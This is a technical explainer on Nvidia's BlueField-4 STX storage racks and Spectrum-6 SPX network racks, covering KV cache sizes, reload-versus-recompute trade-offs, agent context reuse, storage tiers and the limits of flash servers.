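# Nvidia's BlueField-4 STX storage racks and Spectrum-6 SPX network racks in the Vera Rubin platform

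## What the two racks are and where they fit

The BlueField-4 STX and the Spectrum-6 SPX are two of the five kinds of rack in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform of data-center equipment. Nvidia announced both on March 16, 2026, after presenting the platform's main compute rack in January. The STX rack stores data on flash drives, mainly the working context that AI agents build up during a task. The SPX rack holds the switches that carry data between the other racks. Neither rack runs AI models, but Nvidia argues that both keep the costly processors elsewhere in the system busy.

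### The ideas behind them

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task with many steps. The model plans, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or some code), processes the result and continues. Running a trained model is called inference. It happens on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Each GPU keeps the data it needs immediately in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but scarce and sits inside the same package. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and can read it at 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). The model and the context of every user it is serving share this limited space.

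Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, and the limit is how fast the GPU can calculate. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and the limit is memory (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *Nvidia*, 2026, for the research firm SemiAnalysis).

Both phases depend on the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a query from the newest position with the keys of all the tokens before it, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Old keys and values don't change when new tokens arrive, so the model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. Without the cache, a model writing 1,000 tokens would redo about half a million token computations for its own output alone, and would also process the prompt again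 at every step.

Nvidia noted in a January 2026 technical post that the KV cache grows in proportion to the text, while the work of recomputing it grows much faster. It also noted that the cache is disposable, which the whole STX idea depends on. If a drive fails and the cache is lost, the model can recompute it from the text, and the operator loses only time. Storage for the cache can therefore skip the replication and background checks that a company's records need.

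A data processing unit (DPU) is a processor that handles network, storage and security work in place of a server's main processor, the host CPU. BlueField-4 is Nvidia's DPU for the Vera Rubin generation. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) moves data between the memories of two machines without passing it through their CPUs. Scale-up means linking GPUs so tightly that they act as one machine, which Nvidia does with its own NVLink connections. Scale-out means networking many of these machines together over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a rival standard common in supercomputers.

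Network engineers also sort traffic by direction. East-west traffic runs between GPU servers working on the same job, and north-south traffic runs between users, servers and storage. Nvidia has been inconsistent about which the SPX rack carries, mentioning only east-west traffic in its press release but both kinds in its technical post on the full system. The broader description seems better, because context moving from a GPU to an STX rack is storage traffic, which Nvidia classes as north-south in its article on the Spectrum-6 switch.

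### The POD and its five racks

Nvidia calls a data center built to train and run AI models an AI factory. Its reference system for one is the Vera Rubin POD, which has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The main compute rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, so 16 of the 40 racks must be NVL72s. Nvidia does not say in its post on the POD how the other 24 are divided among the remaining four types.

| Rack | Main contents | Job | Number in the POD |
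|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | Trains and runs models | 16 (by division) |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 LPUs, chips with a small but very fast memory | Speeds up decode | Not stated |
| Vera CPU | Up to 256 Vera CPUs | Runs agents' tools and test environments | Not stated |
| BlueField-4 STX | Flash drives and BlueField-4 processors | Stores KV cache and other data | Not stated |
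| Spectrum-6 SPX | Ethernet or InfiniBand switches | Connects the racks | Not stated |

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, derived this list from what an agent does. It thinks, which takes GPUs, and it uses tools and needs them to run fast, which takes CPUs. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang said in the launch keynote that an agent is also "going to pound on memory really hard", which was the stated reason for redesigning the storage.

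The racks' roles overlap more than the table shows. The STX and CPU racks have Spectrum-6 switches in the middle of the rack, and each of the 18 compute trays in an NVL72 has its own BlueField-4, which handles that tray's end of the storage traffic. A customer who buys only the compute racks therefore already owns one end of Nvidia's storage path, unless it uses a different network card, as Patel and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to do.

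### One agent task across the racks

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program fails its tests. The prompt contains the request, a description of the available tools and some source files. It arrives from outside over the north-south network and reaches a group of GPUs in an NVL72 rack, which run prefill on it and store the resulting KV cache in HBM. During decode, the model then writes some reasoning, followed by a request to run the test suite.

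Up to this point, most of the traffic has stayed on the NVLink cables inside one rack. At a site with LPX racks, however, the GPUs and LPUs jointly compute every layer of the model for every output token, so data crosses between racks throughout decode.

The tests run on a CPU rack, not on the GPUs. The rack receives the request over the network, starts a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), executes the program and sends back the output. Compiling code, querying databases and working with files are similar jobs, and one action by the model can trigger dozens of them in sequence, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026). Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, told journalists that these jobs have to be quick to keep the GPUs in use, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026).

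While the tests run, the agent's KV cache sits unused in HBM. The operator's software can keep it there, which leaves less room for other users' caches, delete it, or move it to cheaper memory or storage. Moving it is hardly worthwhile if the tests take a second, but HBM is the wrong place for it if they take twenty minutes or the agent needs approval from a programmer who has gone home. In the design Nvidia described in a June 2026 overview, the serving software chooses between the host's memory, the server's own solid-state drives (SSDs) and the storage rack's shared flash. A cache sent to shared flash leaves the compute rack by RDMA, passes through the network switches and is stored on a drive that every GPU server in the POD can reach.

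When the test results arrive, the software copies the stored cache back into host or GPU memory before decode restarts. The GPUs that resume the task can be different from the ones that started it. Suppose, as a plausible example, that the agent's history has reached 50,000 tokens and the test output adds 2,000. With the cache restored, prefill covers only the 2,000 new tokens. Without it, prefill covers all 52,000, and the full history must be processed again after the next long pause. The STX rack is useful here if fetching the keys and values of 50,000 tokens is faster than recomputing them. That requires both the flash and the network to be fast enough, so it makes sense to look at the two racks together.

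Nvidia claims that STX delivers up to five times the inference throughput of "general-purpose storage architectures", but its March announcement gave no model, context length or rival storage product for that figure. The power efficiency claim is even less precise, and its baseline varies. In its post on the POD, Nvidia promises up to five times the power efficiency of traditional storage. In a separate release about STX, also from March 16, it promises four times that of "traditional CPU architectures for high-performance storage". For the network, Nvidia claims up to five times the optical power efficiency and ten times the resiliency of plug-in optical transceivers. Those figures apply to switches with built-in optics, which are one option for the network rack.

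### Names and dates

Press reports often mix up STX, CMX, Spectrum-6 and SPX, and Nvidia has not made them easy to tell apart. Knowing the order in which the names appeared helps to distinguish them.

BlueField-4 came first. Nvidia introduced it in October 2025 at its GTC conference in Washington as a DPU with a throughput of 800 gigabits a second, made of a ConnectX-9 network adapter and a Grace CPU, the predecessor of Vera. (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces BlueField-4 STX reference architecture for AI storage systems* (2026) puts the unveiling in January, three months late.)

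On January 5, 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Nvidia announced the Inference Context Memory Storage platform (ICMS), which uses the chip to give all the GPU servers in a pod a shared pool of flash for KV caches. Nvidia labels the places where a cache can be stored G1 (GPU memory), G2 (host memory), G3 (local SSD) and G4 (shared storage). It labeled the new tier G3.5.

In March Nvidia renamed ICMS to CMX and introduced STX, the reference design that CMX is built on. A reference design is a set of plans, and this one fixes how many drives, processors, network adapters and switches a storage system should have. StorageReview reports that Nvidia does not sell STX directly. Storage companies such as Dell, IBM, NetApp and VAST Data turn it into products, and manufacturers such as Supermicro build the machines. CMX is the first use of the design. For example, the CMX storage server that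 Supermicro (2026) unveiled the day after the announcement follows the STX design and is built around BlueField-4 processors. Tom's Hardware reverses the relation when it describes the STX rack as an implementation of CMX. STX also has a wider purpose than CMX. Nvidia intends it for training and data analytics as well as inference, so a storage company could in principle build an STX system that holds no KV cache.

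Patel and colleagues regard CMX as ordinary storage servers under a new brand, and the only change they see from earlier flash arrangements is that a BlueField replaces a plainer network adapter. Their description of the hardware seems accurate. But much of the gain Nvidia claims comes from leaving out durability work and fetching caches before the GPU needs them, and you can't tell from the parts alone how much those changes help.

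The same analysts point out that "BlueField-4" now covers two devices, one with a Grace CPU in the NVL72 and one with a Vera CPU in the STX design. Nvidia seems to have changed the CPU in the storage platform over the winter, because its January post still described a 64-core Grace. By June, Nvidia was also using "BlueField-4 STX" for the storage processor, so STX can now mean a design, a rack or a chip.

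Spectrum-6 is a switch chip, though Nvidia also uses the name for the finished switch. Nvidia builds the chip into the SN6000 series of switches, according to the company's hardware manual. The SPX is a rack that holds switches. Spectrum-X is the whole Ethernet platform, including the adapters and software at the servers' end. Despite its name, customers can also order the Spectrum-6 SPX rack with Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches, which belong to a different product line.

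On May 31, 2026, Nvidia added security functions to the storage design and began calling it Vera BlueField-4 STX. The functions are part of DOCA, Nvidia's software framework for BlueField. DOCA Vault restricts which files each AI workload can open, DOCA Argus lets operators see what agents are doing, and DOCA Flow keeps different customers' network traffic separate. All three run on the BlueField-4, which the data already passes through. Nvidia still expected its partners to have STX products ready in the second half of the year.

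*NVIDIA launches Spectrum-6 switch for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) reported the launch on July 22, and Nvidia listed CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first to install the switch. Nvidia did not mention the SPX rack in its article, and companies can put Spectrum-6 switches in their own racks, so the list doesn't show how many customers have bought an SPX.

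## Why agents need more memory than GPUs have

Whether moving an agent's KV cache to flash is worthwhile depends on the cache's size and how long the GPUs would take to rebuild it. Readers can estimate both from a model's published dimensions, without relying on Nvidia's performance claims.

### The size of a KV cache

An attention layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. For every token, the layer stores one key and one value for each KV head, and the head dimension is the length of each. So:

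bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public. It has 80 layers and 8 KV heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and a head dimension of 128, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). At the usual 16-bit precision, each number takes 2 bytes:

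2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A context of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, takes 43 GB. Some newer models accept a million tokens, which would take 328 GB at the same rate. That is more than the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU.

The weights of the 70B model take another 140 GB at 16-bit precision (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). A single Rubin GPU holding those weights has room for the KV caches of only three full-length contexts. Operators usually spread a model over many GPUs and store its weights at lower precision, which leaves more room for caches. But even the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 rack, with 20.7 TB of HBM in total, could hold only about 480 of these caches if they held no weights.

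The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a small model can have a large cache. Llama 2 13B has 40 KV heads in each of its 40 layers and needs 0.82 MB per token by Singh's calculation, two and a half times as much as the newer 70B model. The 70B model needs less because each group of eight query heads shares one KV head. Without that sharing, it would need 2.6 MB per token.

Rubin has 288 GB of HBM per GPU, the same as the previous generation, GB300, although adding more would seem the obvious remedy. Bandwidth rose to 19.2 TB a second, according to a November technical post by Nvidia (2026), somewhat less than the 22 TB reported at launch. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, defends Nvidia's choice to keep capacity the same while raising bandwidth. During decode, the GPU has to read the caches of all its active users for every new token, so extra capacity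 helps only if the GPU can read it in time.

An Nvidia benchmark illustrates this for active users. It runs at 160 tokens per second per user, which leaves about 6 milliseconds per token. In that time the GPU can read at most 120 GB, well under half of its memory, though techniques that generate several tokens in one pass relax this limit. The GPU does not read a paused agent's cache at all, so either extra HBM or much cheaper memory could hold it.

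### Recomputing against reloading

If an operator deletes the cache, the GPUs have to run prefill again. Most of that work falls into two parts. The first is the linear part, in which the model multiplies each token's numbers by its weights. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. For 131,072 tokens:

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 131,072 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

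The second part is attention, which compares every token with all the tokens before it. In each layer, one comparison costs about 4 × 8,192 operations, where 8,192 is 64 query heads times the head dimension of 128. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to compare, and the model has 80 layers:

4 × 8,192 × 80 × 131,072² ÷ 2 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

The total is about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. At an assumed sustained rate of 10 petaflops (10¹⁶ operations a second), prefill takes about 4 seconds. Reading the 43 GB back at 800 gigabits a second, the rated throughput of a BlueField-4, takes 0.43 seconds. In this example, reloading is nearly ten times faster and leaves the GPUs free for other work.

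Reloading's advantage over recomputing grows with the length of the text, because the attention work in recomputing rises with the square of the length. Under the same assumptions, recomputing takes 0.27 seconds at 16,384 tokens and reloading takes 0.05 seconds. At a million tokens, the times are about 145 seconds and 3.3 seconds.

Ibrahim (2026), in *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, puts the comparison in general form. Let *s* be the cache's bytes per token, *R* the number of tokens per second that the GPUs can prefill, and *B* the bandwidth at which the cache arrives. Leaving fixed delays aside, reloading is faster if

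B > s × R

In the 131,072-token Llama example, *R* is about 32,000 tokens a second, so the threshold is 10.5 GB a second. The 800-gigabit link carries 100 GB a second, but several GPUs may have to share it. An NVL72 has one BlueField-4 for every four GPUs, so if all four reload at once, each gets 25 GB a second. Reloading would then be 2.4 times as fast as recomputing, instead of almost ten times, assuming the 10 petaflops is the rate of one GPU.

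Ibrahim also describes a real system in which fetching the cache was slower than recomputing it. Multiverse Computing was serving the model GLM-5.3 on servers with eight B300 GPUs, from the generation before Rubin. The model needs only 48.4 KB of cache per token, and one server could prefill 52,200 tokens a second, so fetching had to exceed about 2.5 GB a second to be faster than recomputing. The company kept its shared cache in Valkey, a database accessed over the network, and a single Valkey instance delivered at most 1.7 GB a second. Fetching the cache of a 16,000-token prompt took 0.88 seconds, while recomputing it took 0.31.

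Under heavy reuse, the slow fetches piled up, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 83 seconds while the GPUs were 7% busy. Ibrahim then split the store across eight Valkey instances, let the GPUs work on other requests during a fetch, and fixed several software bugs. These changes cut the time for the slowest 1% to 0.67 seconds.

Each fetch still had a fixed delay of about a third of a second for scheduling and looking up the data. As a result, prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens could not load faster than the GPUs recomputed them, whatever the bandwidth. Ibrahim ran each test only once, and the store was not built on Nvidia's design, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a cache is not always worth fetching.

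Faster GPUs raise the break-even prefix length because they recompute more quickly, while a more compact cache lowers it. Serving software can account for both by measuring this length in advance. The program in *Building py-kvcache* (2026) does this for each cache storage location and recomputes any prefix too short to be worth loading.

Storage matters as well as speed, because a stored cache takes up space until someone needs it. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) compares the cost of storing and transferring a cache with the cost of prefill, and finds that neither is always cheaper. In one case, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B200 GPUs and a reuse period of one day, recomputing the cache was cheaper. An operator therefore also needs to know how soon and how often the same text will be reused.

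### How often agents reuse their context

Prefix caching, the usual method, can reuse stored keys and values only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. Each token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so a change near the beginning makes everything cached after it unusable. The method works well for agents because they mostly add to the end of their history, and every call to the model repeats the same instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results.

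*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measurements. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median call, the model reused about 119,000 cached tokens, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. Overall, 95.7% of input tokens came from a cache. For a model with Llama's dimensions running at 10 petaflops, prefill would take about 0.04 seconds for the 875 new tokens, compared with about 3.5 seconds per call if the model had to process the full history again.

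Most pauses in these sessions were short. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 13.6 seconds. Users took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and more than 20 minutes in a tenth of cases. The commercial services' caches supplied 97.5% of the input after a tool call, but only 84.4% after a user's message. Misses began to appear after pauses of five minutes, and after an hour almost nothing was left in the cache.

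Even a 95.7% cache hit rate leaves a lot of waste when histories are this long. Only 19% of the tokens that the services processed as new were actually new. The model had already processed the other 81%, and a perfect cache would have kept them.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated what longer storage would achieve, using the pauses in their data:

| Time kept after last use | Share of input from the cache | Paused caches relative to active ones |
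|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 times |
| 5 minutes | About 94% | About 1.9 times |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 times |

Keeping all context for an hour means storing five times as much for paused agents as for active ones. The estimate is idealized, and the sessions came from the researchers' own group, whose habits may be unusual. Still, a smaller set of Claude Code sessions recorded for *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) has a similar pattern. In the median session, finished tools triggered 20 times as many model calls as the user did, and the median session length was 36 minutes. Both groups worked largely at the University of Washington, so they are not fully independent.

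An agent can also start sub-agents, helpers that each handle part of a task, often with their own context. *Capture the lifecycle* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents that a large cloud provider runs for its customers, along with Codex on a set of test tasks. In one of the commercial agents, sub-agents made from 1.6% to 86.5% of the model calls, depending on the request. Some sub-agents reuse their context later, while others use it only once.

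The same text can also appear in several agents' prompts without being at the beginning. *KVShareArena* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement from the KVCOMM project, in which 68% to 88% of tokens were reusable across two to five cooperating agents. Ordinary prefix caching would miss some of these tokens because the agents' prompts can begin differently.

Fu and colleagues found far lower hit rates in practice than Zhu and colleagues did. On a test cluster with 12 GPUs, an ideal cache would have supplied 82.8% of the input on average, but LMCache, a common open-source cache, supplied 28.1%. LMCache deleted the data that had gone unused the longest. This works poorly for agents, because an agent that has just used its context often then waits for a tool. Between 71% and 95% of the deletions removed data that the agents needed sooner than the data that replaced it. At times, over a third of the cache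 consisted of contexts that no agent would use again.

Some of the shortage is therefore a software problem. Fu and colleagues cut the estimated cost of a task by 40% compared with LMCache, without adding memory, by letting the cache distinguish finished contexts from those that were only waiting. An operator who buys a flash tier before fixing this would fill part of it with data from finished contexts.

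### Where a paused cache can wait

Nvidia gives these access times for its tiers G1 to G4:

| Tier | Hardware | Access time | Intended contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | GPU memory (HBM) | Nanoseconds | Caches in active use |
| G2 | Host memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | Caches moving in or out of HBM |
| G3 | Local SSDs | Microseconds | Caches needed again fairly soon |
| G4 | Shared storage | Milliseconds | History, logs and results that must last |

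Host memory can hold more than this table implies. A Vera CPU has up to 1.5 TB of memory and serves two Rubin GPUs, which gives each GPU up to 750 GB. If active caches fill half of a GPU's HBM, or 144 GB, then by Zhu and colleagues' estimate, keeping paused caches for an hour would take 730 GB per GPU. Host memory could just about hold that if the CPU needed none of it for anything else. So coding agents need flash mainly for pauses longer than an hour and to get around the limits of memory that belongs to one server.

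Local SSDs add capacity, but NAND Research's *Improving Inference with NVIDIA's 'CMX' Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* notes that other servers can't use a cache on a local SSD without an extra transfer. If the server with the cache is busy when the agent resumes, the operator has to wait, copy the cache to another server or recompute it. Shared storage solves this because every server can reach it, but companies built it for records that must not be lost. Nvidia argues that this leaves a gap between fast local SSDs (G3) and slow shared storage (G4), and it designed the G3.5 tier to fill that gap.

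The access times in the table make the gap look wider than it is. A one-millisecond delay adds little to the 430 milliseconds it takes to transfer a 43 GB cache, unless the software fetches the cache in small blocks, one after another. A full Llama context has 512 blocks of 256 tokens, the block size Ibrahim's software used, and waiting a millisecond for each would more than double the loading time. Software that requests many blocks at once avoids most of that delay.

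Bandwidth under load is a better argument for a separate tier. According to NAND Research, ordinary storage systems are designed for users who don't all read at the same time, whereas GPU servers read and write caches continuously. The data may also pass through a storage controller, a file server and the host's memory before it reaches the GPU, with a copy at each step. *DualPath* (2026) reports that loading caches from storage largely determines the performance of systems serving long agent tasks. Loading some of the data through the decode servers' network connections, which had spare capacity, nearly doubled throughput for live requests. That gain came from existing connections, so a new storage tier isn't the only way to get more bandwidth.

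### Models with smaller caches

These figures depend on the bytes per token, which model developers have been working hard to reduce. The simplest way is to store each number with fewer bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses about 0.56 bytes per value, including its scaling factors, which shrinks the full Llama context from 43 GB to 12 GB. Singh reports that with simple methods, quality falls faster below 4 bits, so this approach may not reduce memory much further.

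Software can also delete the tokens that seem least important. One method Singh describes keeps about a quarter of the tokens and nearly matches the full cache on general long-text tests. But tasks that depend on an arbitrary earlier detail can fail abruptly, and a coding agent may well need one line from a file it opened an hour ago.

Changing the model saves more memory. DeepSeek-V2 compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one shorter list and needs about 69 KB per token. Hybrid models use full attention in only some layers and mechanisms that need less memory in the others. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a hybrid model with a trillion parameters whose cache is small enough to send between data centers over ordinary Ethernet. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges the cache entries of neighboring tokens, 4 at a time in some layers and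 128 in others. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% the size of one with the common layout that Llama uses.

The most extreme example so far is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from September 2026 that accepts up to a million tokens. Its layers share their caches, so the standard formula no longer applies, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail to repeat the calculation. In the first half of the model, three groups of layers each keep one cache, with one entry for every two tokens. That makes 1.5 entries per token. The layers of the second half all share a single cache with one entry per token, for a total of 2.5. Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits plus scaling factors, or 288 bytes, and another 68 bytes for an index that helps the model find the relevant entries:

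2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

The model also keeps some data on the latest 128 tokens, but that part doesn't grow with the text.

| Model | Bytes per token | 131,072 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | About 360,000 | 47 GB | 360 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 327,680 | 43 GB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 9.1 GB | 69 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 48,400 | 6.3 GB | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.12 GB | 0.89 GB |

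(Some of these models don't accept a million tokens. The GLM-4.7 row follows from Fu and colleagues' figure of 93 GB for 258,000 tokens.)

Models vary widely in how much memory they need per token of context, and Llama is near the top of the range. A million-token context would overflow a Rubin GPU's memory with Llama's layout but takes less than a gigabyte with DeepSeek's. GLM-5.3 needs less than a seventh as much memory per token as GLM-4.7, an older model from the same developer.

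Reloading also becomes much easier. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token during prefill, so processing 131,072 tokens takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, ignoring a small attention term, or 0.2 seconds at 10 petaflops. The cache arrives in about a millisecond at 800 gigabits a second, and the break-even bandwidth is only about 0.6 GB a second, which a single ordinary SSD can deliver. At this size, fixed delays matter more than bandwidth. With the fixed delay of a third of a second that Ibrahim measured on a different system, fetching the cache would take longer than recomputing it but would still save GPU time.

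Flash storage remains useful despite this change, as DeepSeek's own practice suggests. The company keeps the caches of V4.1-Flash in persistent storage for at least 72 hours, and it used SSDs for the same purpose with V4. Flash costs less per byte than HBM or host memory, and even small caches can take up a lot of space when they accumulate over three days. The caches of a million paused sessions at the median length in Zhu and colleagues' data would take about 106 TB.

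With Llama's layout, the same million sessions would need 39 petabytes, far more than the 332 TB of HBM in a Vera Rubin POD. With DeepSeek's, they would fit in a third of that HBM, and the operator could keep them on ordinary SSDs behind an ordinary network, so the case for an especially fast and large flash tier is weaker. The benefit of Nvidia's design therefore depends heavily on which models a customer runs, and the dimensions of the leading closed models are not public.

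Developers may use more context if each token takes less memory, and Elmeleegy mentions agent tasks that process up to 3 million tokens. But an operator would have to keep 368 times as many tokens with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as with Llama 3.1 70B to need the same amount of storage.

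## Inside the STX storage rack

An STX rack stores KV caches in a stack of flash servers with network switches in the middle. In May, the manufacturer Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT, 2026) listed one of these servers with 24 flash drives, two Vera CPUs rated at 450 watts each, and four ConnectX-9 network adapters, each with one 800-gigabit-per-second port. The server is liquid-cooled and about 9 cm high.

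Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on high-performance storage, describes an STX server as little more than two BlueField-4 processors and 24 drives. The drives use NVMe, the usual protocol for fast SSDs, and connect to the processors over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and other components. A DPU such as BlueField-4 is normally a card that assists a host CPU, but an STX server has no x86 host, so the DPU runs the operating system and controls the drives itself. Nvidia described the same arrangement before STX, for a Supermicro flash server in which the Arm cores of the earlier BlueField-3 ran the storage software.

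Cloudian, a storage company and launch partner, divides the STX design into three systems. The front end runs the storage companies' own software on Vera CPUs. A second system uses Rubin GPUs to index documents so that AI models can search them. The back end, which includes the flash servers, uses BlueField-4 processors to store KV caches.

### Two processors called BlueField-4

When Nvidia switched the storage processor from Grace to Vera after January, it kept Grace for the DPU in the compute trays. In its June 2026 datasheet for that DPU, Nvidia treats the "BlueField-4 STX storage processor" as a separate product. The two parts differ considerably:

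| | BlueField-4 DPU | BlueField-4 STX storage processor |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Grace, 64 cores | Vera, 88 cores |
| Memory bandwidth | 275 GB/s | Up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Network | 800 gigabits/s | 1,600 gigabits/s in QCT's May server |
| Main location | GPU compute trays | STX storage servers |

The DPU's memory figure comes from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Nvidia's chip-conference talk in August. The site has suggested to Nvidia the names BlueField-4G and BlueField-4V for the two parts.

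According to Lockwood, each processor in the storage server has 64 cores and 128 GB of memory, which matches the Grace version. This probably reflects Nvidia's January plan, since QCT's server already had Vera CPUs in March. However, some flash servers for context storage use the Grace version. ServeTheHome's *AIC Gets Flashy with 32 SSD Bay JBOF Server* describes one that the manufacturer AIC showed at the Computex trade show. It holds 32 drives and up to four Grace-based DPUs, split into two halves so that one can take over if the other fails. Buyers comparing "BlueField-4" storage servers therefore need to check which CPU each one uses.

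### Capacity, bandwidth and the bottleneck

The four network ports in QCT's May server carry a combined 3.2 terabits a second, or 400 GB a second. ServeTheHome reports the same total for two Vera-based processors. Each of the 24 drives has to deliver 16.7 GB a second to use the ports' full bandwidth.

A drive with the usual four PCIe lanes can't quite do that on PCIe 5.0, which carries just under 16 GB a second over four lanes. PCIe 6.0 doubles the rate. So PCIe 5.0 drives limit the server's read speed, while with PCIe 6.0 drives the limit is the network or something behind it. Writes are slower, because flash drives generally take longer to store data than to read it.

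QCT's March design had twice as many ports, eight at 800 gigabits a second each (QCT, 2026). Using their full bandwidth would have required 33 GB a second from every drive, slightly more than four sixth-generation lanes can carry. The four ports that QCT removed would not have made reads from flash any faster with fifth-generation drives, but they could have nearly doubled the read speed with sixth-generation drives, provided the processors and memory kept up.

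Memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit than either. QCT's May server has 16 memory slots, eight for each CPU, but the company specifies only four modules for CMX, or two for each CPU. Vera reaches 1.2 TB a second with all its memory in place. If bandwidth falls in proportion, two modules give each CPU about 300 GB a second. Each CPU handles half the network traffic, 200 GB a second. Data that goes into memory and out again uses memory bandwidth twice, so this traffic would need 400 GB a second, more than the two modules can supply.

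Vera's 164 MB of on-chip cache offers a way around this. If data spends a tenth of a millisecond in the processor between drive and network, only about 20 MB is in transit at any moment, which fits in the cache. Software that holds the data longer or makes extra copies would have to use main memory, limiting each server to perhaps 300 GB a second instead of 400, so Nvidia has good reason to keep the storage servers' work simple.

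A server's capacity depends on its drives. QCT's server takes the short E3.S format, and Nvidia's article on the BlueField-3 server mentions 60 TB SSDs. With 24 drives of that size, a server would hold 1.44 petabytes (PB), enough for about 33,000 of the 43 GB Llama contexts calculated earlier. The network can send out about nine contexts a second, so reading the whole server once would take about an hour.

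AIC's server can hold far more, about 8 PB with 32 drives of 256 TB each. These drives use QLC flash, which stores four bits per cell. Drives that use TLC flash, which stores three, offer about half the capacity. Four DPUs still provide only 400 GB a second, so reading the full server would take almost six hours. Larger drives let an operator keep idle contexts for longer, but they don't make those contexts load faster.

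Nvidia does not give the number of servers in an STX rack in its article on the POD. Sixteen is a reasonable assumption, because they would take up 32 rack units and leave space for switches and power supplies:

| | One server | Rack of 16 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 24 | 384 |
| Capacity with 60 TB drives | 1.44 PB | 23 PB |
| Network bandwidth | 400 GB/s | 6.4 TB/s |
| Rated power of the CPUs | 0.9 kW | 14.4 kW |

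One such rack would hold 69 times as much data as all the HBM in the POD, but its bandwidth is more limited. The POD's 16 compute racks have 288 trays, each with a BlueField-4 that can receive 100 GB a second, or 28.8 TB a second in total. A storage rack can supply 22% of that, so filling every tray's link would take four and a half of them.

If all 1,152 GPUs loaded caches from one rack at once, each would get 5.6 GB a second. In the Llama example, loading is faster than recomputing only above 10.5 GB a second, so recomputing would be faster here. About 600 GPUs could load at once before each one's share fell to that threshold. Agents resume at different times, which makes so many simultaneous loads unlikely in normal use, but an operator who sized the storage by capacity alone could easily buy too few servers.

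Flash also wears out as it is rewritten, and a cache is rewritten often. Makers commonly rate data-center drives for between less than one and three full writes a day over five years. A server writing at its full network speed would fill its drives 24 times a day. At a rating of one full write a day, the 1.44 PB server can accept an average of only 17 GB a second, about 4% of its network bandwidth.

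With Llama's layout, that is the cache for about 51,000 new tokens a second. In the earlier example, one GPU running prefill continuously produced the cache for 32,000 a second. The drives in one server could therefore keep up with fewer than two such GPUs, and the drives in the whole rack with about 25. The real load is lower because GPUs spend much of their time on decode and reuse most of their input, but the operator still can't save every cache to flash, so the serving software has to choose the ones likely to be needed again. This is mostly not a problem for models with compact caches.

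### How a read and a write travel

A conventional storage server does a lot of work between receiving a request and sending the data. The table shows how a block of KV cache moves from a drive to a GPU. The middle column describes an x86 server with ordinary networking and no special tuning, and the last column describes the STX design.

| Step | Ordinary x86 path | STX path |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | x86 CPU processes the network protocol and looks up the file | Adapter receives the request by RDMA, and the storage processor passes it to the drive |
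| Drive returns the block | Copy 1, into server memory | Copy 1, into the storage processor's memory or cache |
| Decryption and checks | CPU works through every byte and writes the result (copy 2) | BlueField hardware can do this as the data passes |
| Block leaves the server | CPU moves it to a network buffer (copy 3) | Adapter sends it from where it already is |
| Block reaches the GPU server | Adapter puts it in a system buffer (copy 4), and the host CPU moves it to the program's memory (copy 5) | No stop in host memory |
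| Block reaches the GPU | Host memory to GPU memory (copy 6) | Adapter writes straight into GPU memory (copy 2) |

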